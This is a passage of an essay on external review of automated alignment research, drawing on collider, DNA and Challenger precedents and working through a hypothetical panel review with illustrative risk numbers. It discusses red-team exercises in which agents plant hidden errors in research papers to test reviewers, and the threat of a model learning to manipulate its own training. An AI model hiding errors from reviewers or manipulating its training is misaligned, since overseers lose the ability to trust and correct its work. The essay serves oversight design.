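Brookhaven's director could appoint a panel the year before the collider started, because everyone knew roughly when it would start. Berg could also stop at a definite step, before putting his hybrid DNA into bacteria. Automated alignment research has no such starting point, because staff hand over a little more work to AI systems each month without anyone having to decide to begin.

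A first review could take place at several points. Public release is easy to observe, but a company may have used the model for its own research long before then. The Washington Examiner piece addresses this problem by proposing that the president extend his order on AI and cyber threats to systems that companies use only internally. Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people hand over primary responsibility for research once agents outperform them at every relevant task. Waiting until that handover would be too late for a first review, because agents would already have made many of the judgments on which the safety assessment depends.

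It would be better to begin the review at the start of deferral, before a laboratory first decides whether a model is safe to use by relying on an AI-produced claim that no person has independently checked. The laboratory would record in its safety case who checked each important claim and how. A claim with no named checker would trigger the review.

Staff could defer to the models without admitting it. A researcher who approves 50 reports in an afternoon has checked very little, so the record would have to show that someone repeated the experiment or worked through the reasoning. Each new model would also need its own review, since it is in effect a new machine. If reviews start early, a refusal causes little disruption, because people still know how to do the work and the laboratory can go back to checking results by hand.

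### Reviewers, thresholds, opposing teams and reopening

Outside review carries over well, because AI developers have the same conflict of interest that the physicists had. Johnson wrote in *The Black Hole Case* that if a drug company assessed a new drug the way CERN assessed its collider, it would be "a scandal of epic proportions".

Independence does not help if managers can ignore the reviewers. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals had argued against launching in freezing weather, and their managers at first agreed but then overruled them under pressure from NASA. In a good institution, Price says, hospital managers should not be able to override their consultants on critical care. The outsiders who assessed OpenAI's systems in 2026 could only report what they found.

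Cambridge's board shows that ordinary citizens can take part in review, and it suggests that their job should be to judge how much risk the public should bear. A nurse and a nun are unlikely to find a flaw in a method for reading a model's internal activity, but they are as well placed as any engineer to make that judgment. Giving citizens this job would answer part of Blue and Hogan's complaint, although the residents of one city cannot speak for everyone whom an AI system might harm.

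Setting a risk threshold in advance is harder to carry over. AI Impacts found few attempts to set one for AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2 per cent, if the reward were the answers to humanity's greatest questions. A 2 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive means 160 million expected deaths. Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in every ten million flights as a crude upper limit. An AI laboratory has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so whoever set the limit would have to specify whether it applied to each new model or each year.

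The bigger obstacle is that nobody can measure the risk well enough to compare it with such a number. Before *Challenger*, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. Price replies that rough and disputed estimates are unavoidable when people have to decide. He is right, but a laboratory should add conditions it can observe, such as the share of deliberately planted errors its reviewers must catch. Somebody other than the developer should control the threshold, because otherwise the developer can relax it when a competitor moves ahead.

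Opposing teams may work better for automated alignment research than they would have for colliders. Calogero wanted a red team to argue that Brookhaven's experiment was dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which the red team tells an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and the blue team tries to find them with the help of other agents. This would directly measure how often flawed arguments get past reviewers, which Ord and colleagues could only infer from retractions. The measured rate would probably be too low, because people choose the errors to hide, and an agent's own mistakes may be stranger.

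Reviews of automated alignment research should also be reopened when new evidence appears, but more often. Ellis and colleagues revisited CERN's 2003 review five years later, using new experimental results and theory, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the evidence can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that relied on models being unable to do so will become unreliable at the same time.

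A safety case should therefore list its assumptions, and the review should restart when one of them fails. This only works if people learn of the failure, which is a good argument for the compulsory incident reporting that the Washington Examiner piece recommends.

### One hypothetical review

Suppose a laboratory's current model has done most of the alignment research for its successor. The laboratory wants to use the successor as a researcher and to stop having people repeat the current model's work. The review could follow the six questions raised by the atomic bomb. The numbers below are illustrative.

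1. Who convenes it? A public regulator does, because the laboratory has to give notice before it relies on an unchecked claim. At present the developer would convene any such review itself.

2. Who judges? A panel of specialists judges the evidence. None of them owns shares in the company, does paid work for it or expects a job there. A separate red team looks for ways in which the safety case could be wrong. A citizens' board has already set the threshold.

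3. On what evidence? The panel reads the safety case and its list of assumptions. People repeat 300 randomly chosen results, which would take ten people about six weeks at eight hours per result. The red team plants errors to measure how many the panel catches.

4. Against what threshold? Suppose the citizens' board has set a limit of 2 in 10,000, and the safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. On that figure, the model passes. The panel then allows for argument failure. It assumes that ten out of every 30 safety cases of this kind arrive with a serious flaw. In the red team's exercise, the panel caught nine planted errors in ten, so it would approve 21 of the 30 cases, one of them flawed. The chance that an approved case is flawed is therefore about 5 per cent. The panel judges that a flawed case would mean a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total is 0.95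 × 10⁻⁴ plus 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 × 10⁻⁴. This is six times the stated figure, and the model fails.

5. With what stopping power? The panel can refuse permission to defer. The laboratory keeps its model and its staff go on checking the work, so a refusal costs time and does not end the project. A regulator in one country could not stop a laboratory in another from going ahead.

6. Can anyone reopen it? Approval ends when the laboratory trains another model, when an assumption fails or when a serious incident occurs. The laboratory then has to go back to human checking until the panel decides again.

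The result depends heavily on the two numbers the panel supplied. If the panel caught only half of the flawed cases, one approved case in five would be flawed, and the risk would be about 21 times the stated figure. The panel would have to catch about 98 per cent of flawed cases to bring the risk just under the limit. The 1 per cent chance of catastrophe has even less support. If that chance were 10 per cent, the total risk would be about 5 in 1,000, and if it were 0.1 per cent, the total would be about 1.5 in 10,000, within the limit.

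The limit is very high by the standards of the collider debate. With eight billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 10,000 means 1.6 million expected deaths, and even the laboratory's own figure means 800,000. The Brookhaven bound that Kent criticised meant 120 expected deaths. A developer might answer that its research could save many lives, or that a less careful rival would go ahead anyway. These are arguments for accepting the risk, so the citizens' board would have to weigh them when it set the limit, before anyone knew whether this particular model would pass.
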